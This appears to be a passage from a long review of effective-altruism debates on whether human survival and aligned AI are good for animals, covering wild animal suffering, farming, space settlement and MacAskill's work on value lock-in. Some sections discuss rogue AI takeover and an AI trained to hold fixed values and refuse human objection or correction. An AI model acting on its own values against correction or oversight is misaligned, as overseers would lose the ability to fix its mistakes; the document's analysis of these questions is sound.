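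People who think wild lives are bad therefore have a reason, for the animals' sake, to prevent a pandemic that would kill all humans, but that reason doesn't apply to preventing an AI takeover that would leave no animals. Adelstein's 65% is often quoted in debates about AI, but it is his estimate of how likely humans are to reduce animal suffering in the long run. His essay doesn't compare human rule with rule by a rogue AI.

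### Whether humans reduce suffering in the wild

Nearly all animals are arthropods, the group that includes insects, spiders and shrimp. Adelstein (2025) therefore used long-run arthropod numbers in *Long-Run Human Impact On Wild Animal Suffering* to judge whether humans increase or reduce wild animal suffering. Humans have clearly reduced insect numbers for now, but he was less sure about their effect over the next few million years.

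Mass extinctions, including the one Adelstein thinks humans are causing, can affect the number of wild animals in opposite ways. They make ecosystems less productive, which leaves less food for animals. After the extinction that killed the dinosaurs, the ocean plankton at the base of the food chain were unstable for almost 2 million years, and the number of species took 10 million years to recover. However, the survivors of mass extinctions tend to be small animals that breed fast, and a warmer climate may also suit insects. Adelstein judged the loss of productivity more important, because productive rainforests have far more insects than harsh deserts.

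Some of this evidence is weak. Adelstein got his ranking of habitats by arthropod numbers from ChatGPT and didn't know how much to trust it. Critics pointed out that much of the fossil evidence concerns the number of species, not the number of animals, and one common species can outnumber five rare ones combined. Adelstein replied that diversity is the best evidence we have about the distant past.

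He was more confident that wild populations will stay lower as long as civilisation lasts, provided humans don't take wildlife into space. This claim is easier to believe, because surviving humans will keep using land. It is also more directly relevant to human survival, since it doesn't depend on how life recovers from a mass extinction.

If he is right about the insects, Buhler's second condition is easier to meet than the earlier example suggests. Adelstein estimates that there are about 10¹⁸ insects and that humans have reduced their numbers by at least 10%, or roughly 10¹⁷. The factory-farmed land animals and farmed fish alive at any time come to something like 130 billion. That is nearly 800,000 missing insects for every farmed animal, so the two effects would balance if an insect's life were a little over a millionth as bad as a farmed animal's. (Adelstein also claims that each dollar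 given to GiveWell prevents about a trillion years of insect life, which seems to be a slip. His figures give about a trillion years for each person now alive.)

The size of the human effect on wild animal numbers is uncertain. In *Human extinction's impact on non-human animals remains largely underexplored*, an animal advocate who writes as Jo_ reports that people usually cite Brian Tomasik's very cautious estimate of a 5% or 10% decline. Fishing may have increased the number of fish, perhaps because people catch the larger ones that eat the rest. Jo_ found no good estimates of whether mites, nematodes and copepods (tiny crustaceans), which could be far more numerous than insects, become more or less common as the human population grows. By the end, he found the effect of human extinction on animals much less clear than he used to think, though animal advocates often tell him it would massively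 increase the number of wild animals.

Optimists also argue that only a technological civilisation could relieve suffering in nature. Without humans, predation and parasitism could continue for the hundreds of millions of years that Earth may remain habitable for animals, unless another species capable of building such a civilisation evolved. The argument came up in *AGI & Animals Symposium (Thursday 5-7pm UK)*, an online discussion that Tremlett (2026) hosted. Lee Wall, who has worked on aligning AI with animals' preferences, thought AGI would let people do something about wild animal suffering if they wanted to. Jo_ thought that ending it was too unusual an aim for people to adopt deliberately, though he acknowledged that the Bible foretells a lion eating straw like the ox. Alistair Stewart of the Center for Reducing Suffering answered that most people are at least a little sad to see hyenas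 eat a baby gazelle alive, and that they could ask a powerful enough AI to stop this while keeping the beauty of nature.

Jo_ also doubted that kindness would help much. In his view, human land use has changed the total welfare of animals far more than people's feelings about them have. A society that loved animals might keep a great many of them in bad conditions in the wild, on land that an indifferent society might use for something else.

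Jo_ is probably right about the past, when nobody could have redesigned an ecosystem. The past is weaker evidence of what compassionate people would do if they could. But they would also have to notice that a meadow full of insects may contain suffering, and people pity gazelles much more easily than mites.

### Whether wild lives are good or bad

The main argument for pessimism about wild animals is that many species produce far more young than can survive. In a stable population, only about two offspring of each pair live long enough to breed, however many eggs the pair produces. In species that lay thousands of eggs, nearly every animal that hatches dies soon afterwards, often of starvation or predation.

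A hypothetical fish species shows how much this can matter. Suppose a pair has 1,000 young, of which 998 die on their first day and two live for three good years. The survivors have about 2,190 good days in total, so the good and the bad balance if each early death is a little over twice as bad as one of those days is good. Now suppose the pair has a million young and still only two survive. The good and the bad then balance if each early death is about as bad as three minutes of a survivor's life are good. If the newly hatched can suffer at all, early deaths almost certainly outweigh the survivors' happiness in animals that breed on this scale, but those deaths don't count if the newly hatched can't suffer.

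In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng published a mathematical argument that suffering should predominate in nature. In 2019 he and Zach Groff corrected an error in it, and the model no longer indicated whether suffering predominates. A commenter on the forum post *How much do wild animals suffer* had always considered the original proof extremely weak evidence at most, because the model wasn't biologically realistic. The commenter also suggested that short-lived animals, and those with little chance of reproducing, may feel less pain.

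Faunalytics' *Wild Animals Can Live Positive Lives* summarises a paper that is more hopeful about life in the wild. Hunger is unpleasant, but animals enjoy eating and seem to enjoy hunting and foraging. Even an animal that dies young may have enjoyed exploring, and if the survivors live long enough, their pleasure could outweigh the suffering of the rest. This shows that a good life in the wild is possible, but not that it is common.

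In a comment on another post, Buhler argued that natural selection directly favours suffering, partly because experiments find that punishment often changes behaviour more effectively than reward does. He thinks arguments like this may be more reliable than impressions from watching individual animals. But he evidently doesn't consider the argument decisive, because he suspends judgement on whether wild animals would be better off not being born.

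In a report on wild animal welfare, Rethink Priorities (2023), a research group that compares ways of doing good, said that reducing the populations of fast-breeding animals would probably reduce suffering. It also saw reason to suspect that these animals have enough rewarding experiences for their lives to add to total welfare. Both claims can be true because removing an animal removes both its suffering and its pleasure. People who count suffering and pleasure equally would therefore favor different policies from people who give suffering priority.

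Simon Eckerström Liedholm, a biologist at the Wild Animal Initiative, a charity that studies wild animal welfare, thinks it somewhat more likely than not that the bad outweighs the good in wild animals' lives, but he is very uncertain. He notes that for someone who has no idea which is greater and gives both equal weight, a change in the number of animals doesn't change expected welfare. The number does matter on a view that gives more weight to suffering. Humans could add far more animals than they could remove, because they could fill an almost unlimited number of planets with them.

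### Whether animal farming would end

Many people who expect AGI to be good for animals are thinking of cheap substitutes for meat. Raising a whole animal to eat parts of it is inefficient, and Wall has a strong intuition that the best possible way to make meat, or something tastier, doesn't require an animal that can suffer. He gives more than an 85% chance that factory farms will no longer exist 100 years after AGI. Before then, conditions could get worse, because farmers are starting to use sensors and software to manage animals more intensively. He could imagine this continuing until later this century, when meat grown in vats becomes cheap enough to compete at scale.

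Hannah McKay, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, is less confident that AGI would solve the problem. Wealthy societies have industrialised farming while reporting more concern for animals, so greater wealth and concern may not be enough. AGI could also make ordinary farms cheaper to run, and it isn't clear whether farms or the substitutes would improve faster. According to a machine-written summary that Tremlett posted, McKay thinks cultivated meat, which is grown from animal cells, is unlikely to overcome all the regulatory, political and consumer barriers it faces. For example, with four barriers and a 70% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all four would be about 24%.

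Some of the barriers already exist. Italy banned cultivated meat in 2023, Florida and Alabama banned its sale in 2024, and Texas followed in 2025 with a two-year ban. Wall doesn't expect state laws or consumers' habits to last long after AGI, unless something locks them in. McKay's chain of barriers looks more serious over ten years than over a hundred, because a company that fails to change the law in one decade can try again in the next. Cultivated meat is also only one possible substitute, and farming would decline if any of them succeeded.

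AI could also stop well short of transforming the world. *Reflections on AI Safety vs. AI x Animals without a clear conclusion*, by Kevin Xia, describes futures in which AI remains a useful tool and humans are more or less all right, but it makes factory farming more efficient at the animals' expense. Xia doubts that people who work on AI safety will give these futures much attention, since they involve no catastrophe for humans. Buhler adds that even a society that cares deeply about animals might farm more fish, shrimp and insects.

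If animal farming ends, the harm human survival does to farmed animals will be enormous but limited. A century of slaughter at the 2024 rate would kill about 8.8 trillion land animals. Human survival could have a far larger effect on wild animals, good or bad, over the hundreds of millions of years that Earth may stay habitable. The end of farming therefore wouldn't refute Buhler, but the long-term question would then depend mostly on wild animals.

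### The probabilities people give

Several contributors to the debate put numbers on the future for animals, but they were not all estimating the same thing.

| Who | Estimate | What it is an estimate of |
|---|---|---|
| Eckerström Liedholm | about 30% | If AGI leaves humans at least as well off as now, animals have more good experiences than bad ones, and a meaningfully better balance than today |
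| Dickens | 70% | A superintelligent AI that is aligned with humans is good for animals |
| Kankyoku | no clear figure of his own | He says the debate's threshold of 70% "may well be right" |
| Wall | over 85% | Factory farms no longer exist 100 years after AGI |
| Adelstein | about 65% | Humans reduce animal suffering in the long run |

Eckerström Liedholm thinks developers are most likely to succeed by giving AI something close to the values of an average person today, and those values permit factory farming. He agrees that farming may become obsolete, but sees less reason to expect help for wild animals, because most people ignore their suffering. He also thinks that if AGI arrives in the next five years or so, attitudes will have little time to change first.

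Dickens (2026) writes in *I used to think aligned ASI would be good for all sentient beings* that he once expected developers to build an artificial superintelligence (ASI) that acts on what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. He was fairly confident that such an AI would care about animals. Developers instead train current models on people's preferences or on written lists of values, and he doesn't know what a superintelligence made this way would do.

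He gives a 15% chance that methods like today's will work, and a 30% chance that researchers will have time to solve the problem properly, either because people decide not to build superintelligence yet or because progress is slow. In the remaining 55%, AI kills everyone or his whole way of thinking about the problem is wrong. He puts the chance of a good result for animals at 50% with today's methods and 80% with a proper solution, so the overall chance if either succeeds is (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.15 × 0.50) / 0.45 = 70%. Changing the odds of the two kinds of success could move this only between 50% and 80%. He says the 50% is close to a coin toss, so the precision of the final figure is misleading.

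The machine-written summary attributes about 70% to Aidan Kankyoku, an animal advocate, but his essay takes that figure from the wording of the motion. Kankyoku said many people who work on AI alignment would also give AGI at least a 70% chance of going well for humans. Multiplying the two gives 49%, so even optimists on both questions could see about a 50% chance that animals do badly. He argued that even a 90% chance of a good outcome for animals would leave too much risk to ignore.

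Part of the gap between 30% and 70% comes from different definitions. Dickens thinks that an aligned AI might use so much of Earth's resources that no wild animals remained, and he would count that as an improvement on the present. It wouldn't clearly meet Eckerström Liedholm's standard, because there would be no good and bad animal experiences to compare. Eckerström Liedholm also includes futures that are only as good for humans as the present, and these seem less likely to change animals' lives greatly.

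These figures alone don't show whether animals are better off if humans keep control, because that also depends on how good or bad each outcome would be. In his cost-effectiveness model, Dickens values the world after a takeover at zero for animals. He assumes that if an aligned AI is bad for them, it will be only 1% to 10% as bad as the good outcome is good, because the good outcome would be designed for flourishing. With a 70% chance of a good outcome valued at +1 and a 30% chance of a bad one valued at −0.1, human control is worth +0.67 to animals. But Dickens says a future filled with wild animal suffering could reasonably count as 100 times as bad as the good outcome is good, or worse. At −100, human control is worth about −29. It breaks even when the bad outcome is about 2.3 times as bad as the good one is good, so the result depends far more on how bad the bad outcome could be than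 on whether the chance of a good one is 70% or 60%.

### Animals in space

Space settlement could produce a worst case of that size. Farms are unlikely to be a large part of it, because raising animals on another planet would take land, water, breathable air and a lot of energy. A civilisation able to travel between planets would almost certainly have ways to make food with fewer resources. Ecosystems are a greater concern, because people might want living planets for their beauty, or need plants and animals to make a planet habitable.

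In *Animals and Longtermism*, Horta and Rozas (2024) warn that indifference to animals could make the use of animals worse and help spread wild animal suffering. *Does focusing on animal welfare make sense if you're AI-pilled?* argues that it will be possible to build beautiful ecosystems that contain no suffering, but only with deliberate effort, because copying nature exactly is the obvious default and few people give wild animals much thought.

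At the symposium, Jo_ argued that a human-friendly AI is more likely than a rogue one to fill other planets with animals. He put the chance at 0.1% or less for a rogue AI, and thought it at least ten times as high for a human-friendly one. He expects either kind to be good for animals in most cases, since it would probably end farming and use land for other things.

Even a small chance of spreading animal suffering to other planets could matter. Suppose an AI will either end animal suffering on Earth, which is worth +1, or spread it to other planets, which is worth −1,000. A rogue AI with a 0.1% chance of spreading it has an expected value of 0.999 − 1, or about zero. A human-friendly AI with a 1% chance has an expected value of 0.99 − 10, or about −9. The human-friendly AI is then much worse for animals in expectation, even though it has a 99% chance of being good for them.

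Tremlett offered a counterargument, which he said he held very lightly. He argued that more capable AIs are harder to align, and that only the most capable could make other planets habitable. Most futures in which an AI can do this would therefore involve a rogue AI, so wild animals may spread to other planets more often when alignment fails than when it succeeds.

Jo_ doubted both premises. He thought a system that only matched humans could already be very hard to align, so more capability might not add much difficulty. He also thought settling planets might not need the most capable AI, since humans could perhaps eventually do it themselves. He granted that the two premises together could weaken his estimate.

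Another problem with Tremlett's argument is that it concerns how common rogue AIs are, while Jo_'s estimate concerns how each kind of AI would behave. On Jo_'s figures, a rogue AI able to settle planets has a 0.1% chance of spreading wildlife and a friendly one has a 1% chance. Suppose that 90 out of every 100 such AIs are rogue. The 90 rogue AIs would spread wildlife in an expected 0.09 cases and the 10 friendly ones in 0.1. If 95 were rogue, they would account for most of the expected cases. But alignment research aims to make AIs friendly instead of rogue, and each AI changed in this way would still become ten times as likely to spread wildlife.

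Jo_'s figures are the weaker part of his case. Wall asked why a human-friendly AI would put animals on other planets if its makers weren't committed to wild nature for its own sake. He suggested it might do so by accident, or people might want whole planets of animals for entertainment. Jo_ agreed there could be many reasons. He had assumed that few people in AI companies hold strong ecological views, but thought such values could still get locked in. He also expects digital minds to outnumber animals among the beings that matter, and doesn't think his conclusion should guide anyone's decisions.

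Adelstein, by contrast, expects human expansion into space to do somewhat more good than harm, though he is very uncertain. He thinks people might spread suffering to other planets, but might also create huge numbers of very happy digital minds or relieve any animal suffering they find there. Most of the good he has in mind would go to digital minds, so his argument does little to show whether expansion would be good for animals.

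### Evidence that would move each side

If meat substitutes became cheap, legal and popular, Buhler's argument would matter less but would still stand, because farms would have operated until then. Optimists would need evidence about wild animals to show that human control is good for animals. No large project to improve the lives of small wild animals exists yet. If one succeeded, with careful checks for side effects, it would be evidence that people can deliberately help these animals, and wide public support for it would be evidence that people want to.

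Research into very young and very small animals could matter most to people whose argument relies on humans reducing wild animal populations. If insect larvae and newly hatched fish felt nothing, most of the supposed benefit would disappear. If they did feel and their short lives were pleasant on the whole, reducing their numbers would be harmful. Adelstein would also have to reconsider if the total number of arthropods were stable or growing while the number of species fell.

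If there were firm evidence that a rogue AI would leave wildlife alone, people who think wild lives are bad would have more reason to favour human control, since after a takeover animals would go on suffering with nobody to help them. People who think wild lives are good would have less reason to favour it, because a takeover would no longer threaten the animals. Serious plans to take whole ecosystems into space would support Jo_'s view, especially if the planners showed no interest in the animals' welfare.

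Eckerström Liedholm said he would reconsider his 30% estimate if he turned out to be badly wrong about when AGI will arrive, or if the public and current AI models gave more weight to animals than he thinks. He would also do so given clear evidence that AI can go well for humans only if it works out what they ought to value instead of obeying their present wishes, or evidence that people will keep extending their moral concern after AGI. He also wants to know whether simulated animals would have good or bad lives, because he counts them as animals. He later added that almost all future experiences might belong to simulated minds that resemble neither humans nor animals. In that case, what happened to animals might not determine whether the future went well.

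## Whether human values will improve before they become fixed

Eckerström Liedholm thinks attitudes to animals will have little time to change if AGI arrives in the next five years or so. The same worry applies to human values in general. Optimists expect our descendants to have better values than we do, because they will have more time to think, more wealth to spend on others and AI advisers to point out their mistakes. Sceptics expect AI to let whoever holds power at the time make their own values govern the future permanently, an outcome known as value lock-in.

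In the essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) considers whether human values will improve and whether they will become fixed. In two of the essays, he and Fin Moorhouse, his colleague at Forethought, argue that only a narrow range of futures would be nearly as good as possible, and that people probably won't all come to want one of them. They think bargaining between people with different values offers a better chance of reaching such a future. MacAskill then argues that choices people make this century could shape the future for as long as civilisation lasts.

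### Quality against survival

The series begins with the earlier comparison between survival and quality. If the chance of survival is 80% and surviving futures are worth 10% of the best feasible one, perfecting those futures would add 0.72 and removing the risk would add 0.02, so MacAskill's ratio of 36 is correct. Doing both would add 0.92, which is 0.18 (0.2 × 0.9) more than the sum of the separate gains. Removing the risk would therefore be worth 0.20 once the surviving futures were perfect, ten times as much as before.

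The ratio is very sensitive to the two inputs. It rises to 361 if survival is 95% likely and surviving futures are worth 5%, and falls to 1 if both figures are 50%. The ratio also compares two complete solutions that nobody knows how to achieve. It is more useful to know that raising the value of surviving futures from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as removing all the risk to survival (0.8 × 0.025 = 0.02). MacAskill thinks the strongest objection to his view is that people may not know how to make even small improvements of this kind.

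All these figures assume that the average surviving future is good. Suppose the 10% consists of 15 points of happiness minus 5 points of suffering. In a footnote, MacAskill estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve about four to ten times as much weight as good things. If the 10% doesn't already include that weighting, a weight of four makes the average surviving future worth 15 − 20 = −5%. Removing the risk of extinction would then do harm, changing expected value by 0.2 × (−0.05) = −0.01, and the ratio of 36 would no longer apply. Work on quality would look even better, since halving the suffering would add 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.08 and make the average surviving future good again.

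In *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse*, one reader expected future people to be so different from us that the future should count as neutral in expectation. Moorhouse replied that he and MacAskill don't think negative futures are very unlikely or safe to ignore, but left them out to keep their argument focused. That choice is reasonable, but it means the Better Futures series can't settle whether survival is good.

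### Why the target may be narrow

MacAskill and Moorhouse define a best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. They call a future "mostly great" if it is at least half as valuable, meaning at least as good as a 50-50 gamble between a best feasible future and extinction.

They imagine a "common-sense utopia" in which a hundred billion people are free and wonderfully happy, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Most people would probably consider this close to perfect, but its inhabitants could be making a terrible mistake without noticing. It might be wrong for them to own digital minds, even ones that enjoy their work, or to leave most of space empty when it could hold flourishing lives. But an environmentalist might prefer the empty space, so no choice is safe on every moral view.

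To show how much one mistake can matter, MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, each between 0 and 1. If a future scores 0.94, 0.98, 0.03, 0.89, 0.99 and 0.87, the scores average 0.78, but their product is only 0.02. With five independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, the expected value of the future is (1/2)⁵, or about 0.03.

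*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* calls this model a major mistake because people could easily produce futures with negative value. The model multiplies only positive numbers, so it can't represent such futures. The critic also argues that with hundreds of factors, the average future might have 10⁻²⁰ of the value of a near-best one, so improving the future's quality would be worthwhile even if it were extremely hard. The first objection is correct, but the second is less convincing because the best feasible future is a percentile of the possible outcomes, so its value also falls as the number of factors grows. With 67 factors, the average future scores about 10⁻²⁰ on the model's own scale, which is still a few tenths of a per cent of the best feasible future's score.

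A more general argument for a narrow target doesn't depend on this model. On the total view, value grows roughly in proportion to the resources that people use well. An ideal society that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of the possible value, because there are about 20 billion galaxies within reach.

Other views put a ceiling on value, but they make the target easy to hit only if the ceiling applies to the total good minus the total bad. Suppose instead that good and bad things count separately and symmetrically, and that one star system full of good lives is enough to get halfway to the ceiling. Then one star system's worth of suffering takes away half of the maximum, however well things go around the other 10²² stars. MacAskill and Moorhouse find it implausible to apply the ceiling to the net total, partly because a tiny change in the balance between good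 and bad could then turn a worthless future into a nearly perfect one.

MacAskill isn't comfortable with the alternative either. Tremlett (2025) invited him and four others to discuss these questions online in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*. MacAskill considered a choice between a guaranteed common-sense utopia and a gamble with a 10% chance of a utopia 20 times as large and a 90% chance of extinction. If value is proportional to size, the gamble is worth twice as much (0.1 × 20 = 2), but he thought taking it would be problematic. He said he had no positive view he was excited about. Anyone who shares his reaction has some reason to think a good future is easier to reach than the essays suggest.

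A target that humanity will probably miss may also be a poor guide to action. In the discussion thread with Moorhouse, a reader named Rafael preferred to think of society as a ship that people should keep improving so that it drifts towards better waters, rather than one heading for a small island. He also cited the philosopher Gerald Gaus, who discusses cases where the nearest improvement leads away from the ideal.

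Moorhouse answered that aiming for great futures is a rule of thumb for finding the actions with the highest expected value, and that nobody should simply take whichever gamble makes a great future most likely. He hopes both approaches will lead to similar actions, such as preventing a few people from gaining too much power. He also warned against treating a future as empty or neutral because it has only a tiny fraction of the best feasible value, since it could still be vastly better than today's world.

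### Evidence from past moral change

Moral progress will probably continue if it has a dependable cause, such as better education, but it may not if it depended on lucky events. MacAskill argued in *What We Owe the Future* that the abolition of slavery was not inevitable. In the essays, he and Moorhouse point out that many countries abolished slavery because of pressure from Britain. Those countries' decisions are therefore not independent evidence that humanity was bound to reject slavery.

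Pressure can also change what people sincerely believe. The Mormon Church endorsed polygamy until 1890, when its president, under intense pressure from the American government, announced a revelation against it. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. Both cases show that better values can spread even if not everyone reaches them by reasoning. That is encouraging, but worse values could spread the same way.

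MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that modern values might be less individualistic if China had industrialised first, or more authoritarian if Germany had won the Second World War. Liberal values may instead have spread because they help industrial economies grow. That would make the trend less accidental, but it might not continue in an economy where human labour has no value. We also judge the past by present-day values, so almost any path to the present will look like progress.

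The survey evidence is mixed. In the World Values Survey, societies put less weight on tradition and survival and more on self-expression as they industrialise and then move beyond industry. But MacAskill and Moorhouse also cite a study by Joshua Conrad Jackson and Danila Medvedev, who found that values had moved apart over 40 years. Acceptance of things like divorce and homosexuality grew in Europe, Oceania and the Americas, but stayed level or fell in Africa and Asia. MacAskill and Moorhouse had not vetted the study, and results like these depend on which values researchers choose to measure.

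Animals are a harder test, because they can't campaign for themselves as enslaved people did. Factory farming did not exist in 1900, and it grew during the same century in which many societies became more liberal. Meat consumption is still rising. People say in surveys that they care about farm animals, but this concern has not stopped factory farming.

Digital minds could be even worse off. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that people could design them never to complain, and even to enjoy servitude that is nonetheless bad. They would then never make the kind of protest that has driven much of the moral progress so far.

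### Whether reflection would bring agreement

In the optimists' best case, most people with power find the right moral view and want to act on it. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this "widespread, accurate, and motivational convergence". If it were likely, even a dictator might produce a great future, and a surprising number of readers of drafts of their essay believed this.

AI could help people think. It could correct their factual mistakes, which cause some moral disagreements. For example, two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects. AI advisers could also simulate what a person would believe after millions of years of reflection.

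MacAskill and Moorhouse don't expect this to produce agreement. People with very different aims agree about health and money today because both are useful for almost anything. With better technology, someone who values only pleasure might want to create blissful minds with hardly any desires, while someone who values satisfying desires would think those minds lacked nearly everything of value.

The two writers compare moral reflection to a walk. People who start together and walk ten metres in different directions are still close, but after a hundred miles they may be very far apart. In a footnote they model this as a random walk, in which the expected distance between two people grows with the square root of time, so a hundred times as much reflection would leave them ten times as far apart. The model assumes that nothing pulls people towards the truth, which optimists would dispute.

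If there are objective moral truths, people might converge on them. But MacAskill and Moorhouse think the truth would probably seem weird or even alien to most people, who might refuse to act on it or prefer not to learn it. If there are no such truths, people have little reason to reach the same values, because they start from different intuitions and reflect in different ways. Even two utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best, and each might consider the other's ideal future a waste of most of the universe.

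AI might also be a poor moral adviser. In the discussion thread with Moorhouse, one participant warned that developers train AI with huge amounts of data or quick feedback, and philosophy offers neither. AI could then become better at making bad moral arguments persuasive than at finding good ones. Another participant expected AI to speed up philosophy more than science, because philosophers don't have to wait for experiments. Skipping experiments does save time, but it also makes it harder to check whether the AI is right.

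Optimists about wealth argue that people soon run out of things to buy for themselves, so the very rich are likely to spend more on others. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires own $16 trillion, which would earn about $800 billion a year at a 5% return. They estimate that billionaires give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that income. But most of the income is reinvested, and they guess that giving makes up between 20% and 50% of what billionaires actually spend, which is much more encouraging. The rich could also spend on monuments to themselves or on harmful causes, so generosity doesn't guarantee good values.

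### Bargaining instead of agreement

People might not need to agree on values if they can trade. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia and a minority holds the total view. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority could have all the other galaxies within reach, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. A minority that cared about digital minds could pay everyone else to treat them well, if good treatment were cheap.

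Trade works less well between groups that both want as much of the universe as possible. MacAskill and Moorhouse guess that altruists will be about ten times as common among people whose wants keep growing in proportion to resources as among people in general. If one person in 1,000 were an altruist, altruists would make up about one in 100 of this group, which would also include people who simply want to own more galaxies. If the group divided its resources equally, the altruists would control about 1% of them and would still disagree with one another about how to use that share.

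Bargaining also makes threats possible. Using 1% of all resources to carry out the worst threats would lower the value of an otherwise perfect future from 100% to 98% if good and bad counted equally, and to −1% (99 − 100) if bad things counted a hundred times as much. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit they have not studied threats closely, despite the subject's importance. They suggest that preventing threats is worth a lot of effort, even if it requires sacrifices.

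These arguments about convergence and trade led MacAskill to revise his book's estimate of less than 1%. He first raised it to nearly 10%, then lowered it slightly, to between 5% and 10%.

### How values could become permanent

Even if reflection and bargaining work, they take time. Values have always changed in the past, partly because rulers die and their successors want different things. Some people therefore expect attempts to shape the values of the far future to have no lasting effect, whereas extinction is permanent. Mogensen raised this objection with MacAskill in Tremlett's symposium and asked whether his case depended on lock-in happening soon. MacAskill replied that lock-in this century was "quite a bit more likely" than extinction. Mogensen's gut reaction was that extinction was at least as likely, though he said he hadn't thought about it much. The comparison depends partly on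 what counts as lock-in.

MacAskill also replies to people who dismiss work on values but want to prevent an AI takeover. A rogue AI would probably build its own civilisation, so preventing a takeover is good for the far future only if human rule would be better. Someone who thinks they can judge that should explain why they can't also judge whether one human-run future would be better than another.

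MacAskill takes his clearest route to lock-in from work by Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. In their scenario, a dominant government or company writes a constitution and trains an AGI to enforce it. It puts the AGI in charge of military and police robots, and stores copies in many places so that nobody can destroy them all. Whenever the AGI has learned or changed, its operators reload the original copy to check that the current version still has the same goals. This would be like asking James Madison, rather than today's Supreme Court, what the American constitution means.

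This plan works only if people know how to give an AI lasting goals of their choice. Success in alignment would therefore make this kind of lock-in easier, even though it would make a takeover by a rogue AI less likely.

People could also build their values into the next generation. Most future minds will probably be AIs, and their designers will choose what those AIs want. A dictator who could design citizens to sincerely support the regime wouldn't need to spy on them. Values could also become fixed without a dictator, if every society trained its AIs to share its current morality and so lost the new minds that might have questioned it. Judging by present attitudes, that morality would probably include indifference to most animals.

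If a few people held most of the power, fewer moral views would have influence, and the rulers could avoid hearing arguments against their own views. People who seize power are also more likely than others to be sadistic or psychopathic. With advanced technology, rulers might live indefinitely or replace their officials with copies of themselves.

Rulers could secure permanent power in stages. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", which a government reaches if it uses 10 secure years to arrange 20 more, then uses those to arrange another 40. Suppose its chance of losing power is 10% in the first period and halves in each later period. Its chance of never losing power is then about 81%. If the risk stayed at 10% in every period, the government would almost certainly fall eventually.

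Early settlement of space could have similar effects. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's total output would be enough to send small probes to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. He thinks star systems will probably be easier to defend than to attack, in which case whoever claims them first could keep them. A "finders keepers" rule would give nearly everything to the most powerful groups at the time, while an auction would favour the richest.

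He expects events this century to remove about a third of the uncertainty (measured as variance) about how valuable the future will be, mostly through events other than human extinction or AI takeover. His personal estimate assumes that AGI will probably arrive within our lifetimes and bring explosive technological progress.

### Fixed values or deference

The more easily an AI can make values permanent, the more it matters whose values it has. Developers could train an AI to hold particular values and act on them even when people object, or to defer to human judgement and accept correction. MacAskill wants advanced AI to be correctable and also to have good, reflective values of its own.

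If AI defers to people, mistakes stay reversible, but the AI serves whoever gives the orders. An AI that always obeyed would help a dictator take power or help a farmer run a cruel farm more efficiently. An AI with its own values might refuse, but if those values were bad, people might never get the chance to change them. Developers would also have to choose those values for everyone else. Tyler John, another participant in Tremlett's symposium, described attempts to steer the far future as long-term power grabs by people with a particular set of values, though he called this view cynical and oversimplified.

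Deference has another weakness for animals and digital minds, because people usually correct mistakes when somebody complains, and these beings can't complain or may have been designed not to. An AI trained to protect them could do so even if most humans didn't care. But an AI that permanently held the values of today's average person would accept factory farming, and later reformers would have to overcome the AI as well as the farmers. An AI could also make the opposite mistake by giving full political rights to digital minds that multiply quickly. These minds would soon be able to outvote humans, which on some moral views would mean losing almost everything worthwhile.

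Suppose people begin by treating digital minds badly, and have a 5% chance each decade of permanently correcting this. If AI defers to people, the chance that they have corrected it after a century is about 40%. If developers have a 40% chance of training the right treatment into AI at the start, fixed values do better for the first hundred years and deference does better after that. Deference loses its long-term advantage if someone locks in the bad treatment during that century, and a great many minds may suffer in the meantime.

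Combining the two approaches depends on AI being able to reason well about morality. In the discussion thread with Moorhouse, a reader worried that moral knowledge might require a moral sense that machines lack. Moorhouse saw no strong reason why an AI couldn't reason about morality as humans do. He was more worried that it would tell people what they wanted to hear, because people disagree about what good moral reasoning looks like and so can't easily train an AI to do it. If a deferential AI flattered its users, they could still correct mistakes but would be less likely to notice them.

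Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether to pause AI development to work on this. One wanted to pause now, so that the first human-level systems would be competent and critical moral advisers. Another thought a pause would plausibly do ten times as much good once AI was capable enough to help. The first replied that by then AI might speed up everything except philosophy, and that an early pause could make a later one easier to arrange.

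MacAskill hopes society can avoid choosing final values too soon. He wants it to reach "viatopia", his term for a state from which it can steer itself towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. In viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful thought while keeping many futures open. Someone would still have to set and enforce rules to keep those futures open. A society could meet all of these conditions and still leave animals and digital minds out of its decisions, unless its rules gave somebody the job of speaking for them.

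## Where AI-safety and animal-welfare advocates divide

The evidence, most of it from the EA Forum, where both groups write, only partly supports the view that AI-safety workers accept the positive-future premise and animal advocates reject it. AI-safety workers try to keep advanced AI under human control, and animal advocates have reason to worry about that because humans run the factory farms. Still, some animal advocates think the best thing they can do for animals is to join the work on AI safety. Others suspect that this work will make things worse for animals, and quite a few people say they have no idea.

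### The debate of March 2025

The EA Forum's *existential choices debate week*, from 17 to 23 March 2025, debated a motion that work to make "our" extinction less likely is better "on the margin" than work to improve the futures in which "we" survive. Users could place themselves on a front-page scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

Tremlett (2025), in *Discussion Thread*, defined "on the margin" as where the next talented person or funder with no prior preference would do the most good, and "we" as intelligent life that began on Earth, including AI. Improvements to futures in which "we" survive had to come from something other than preventing extinction.

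People who agree that survival is good could still vote on opposite sides of the motion, which didn't ask that question. Suppose two people both value survival at +100 and extinction at zero. The first puts the chance of extinction at 50%, so removing the risk adds 50 in expected value, while making surviving futures 1% better adds only 0.5. The second puts the chance at 0.5%, so removing the risk adds 0.5 and the 1% improvement adds about 1. If the two projects were equally hard, the first person would vote for reducing extinction risk and the second for improving surviving futures. Someone who expected the future to be bad would vote with the second person.

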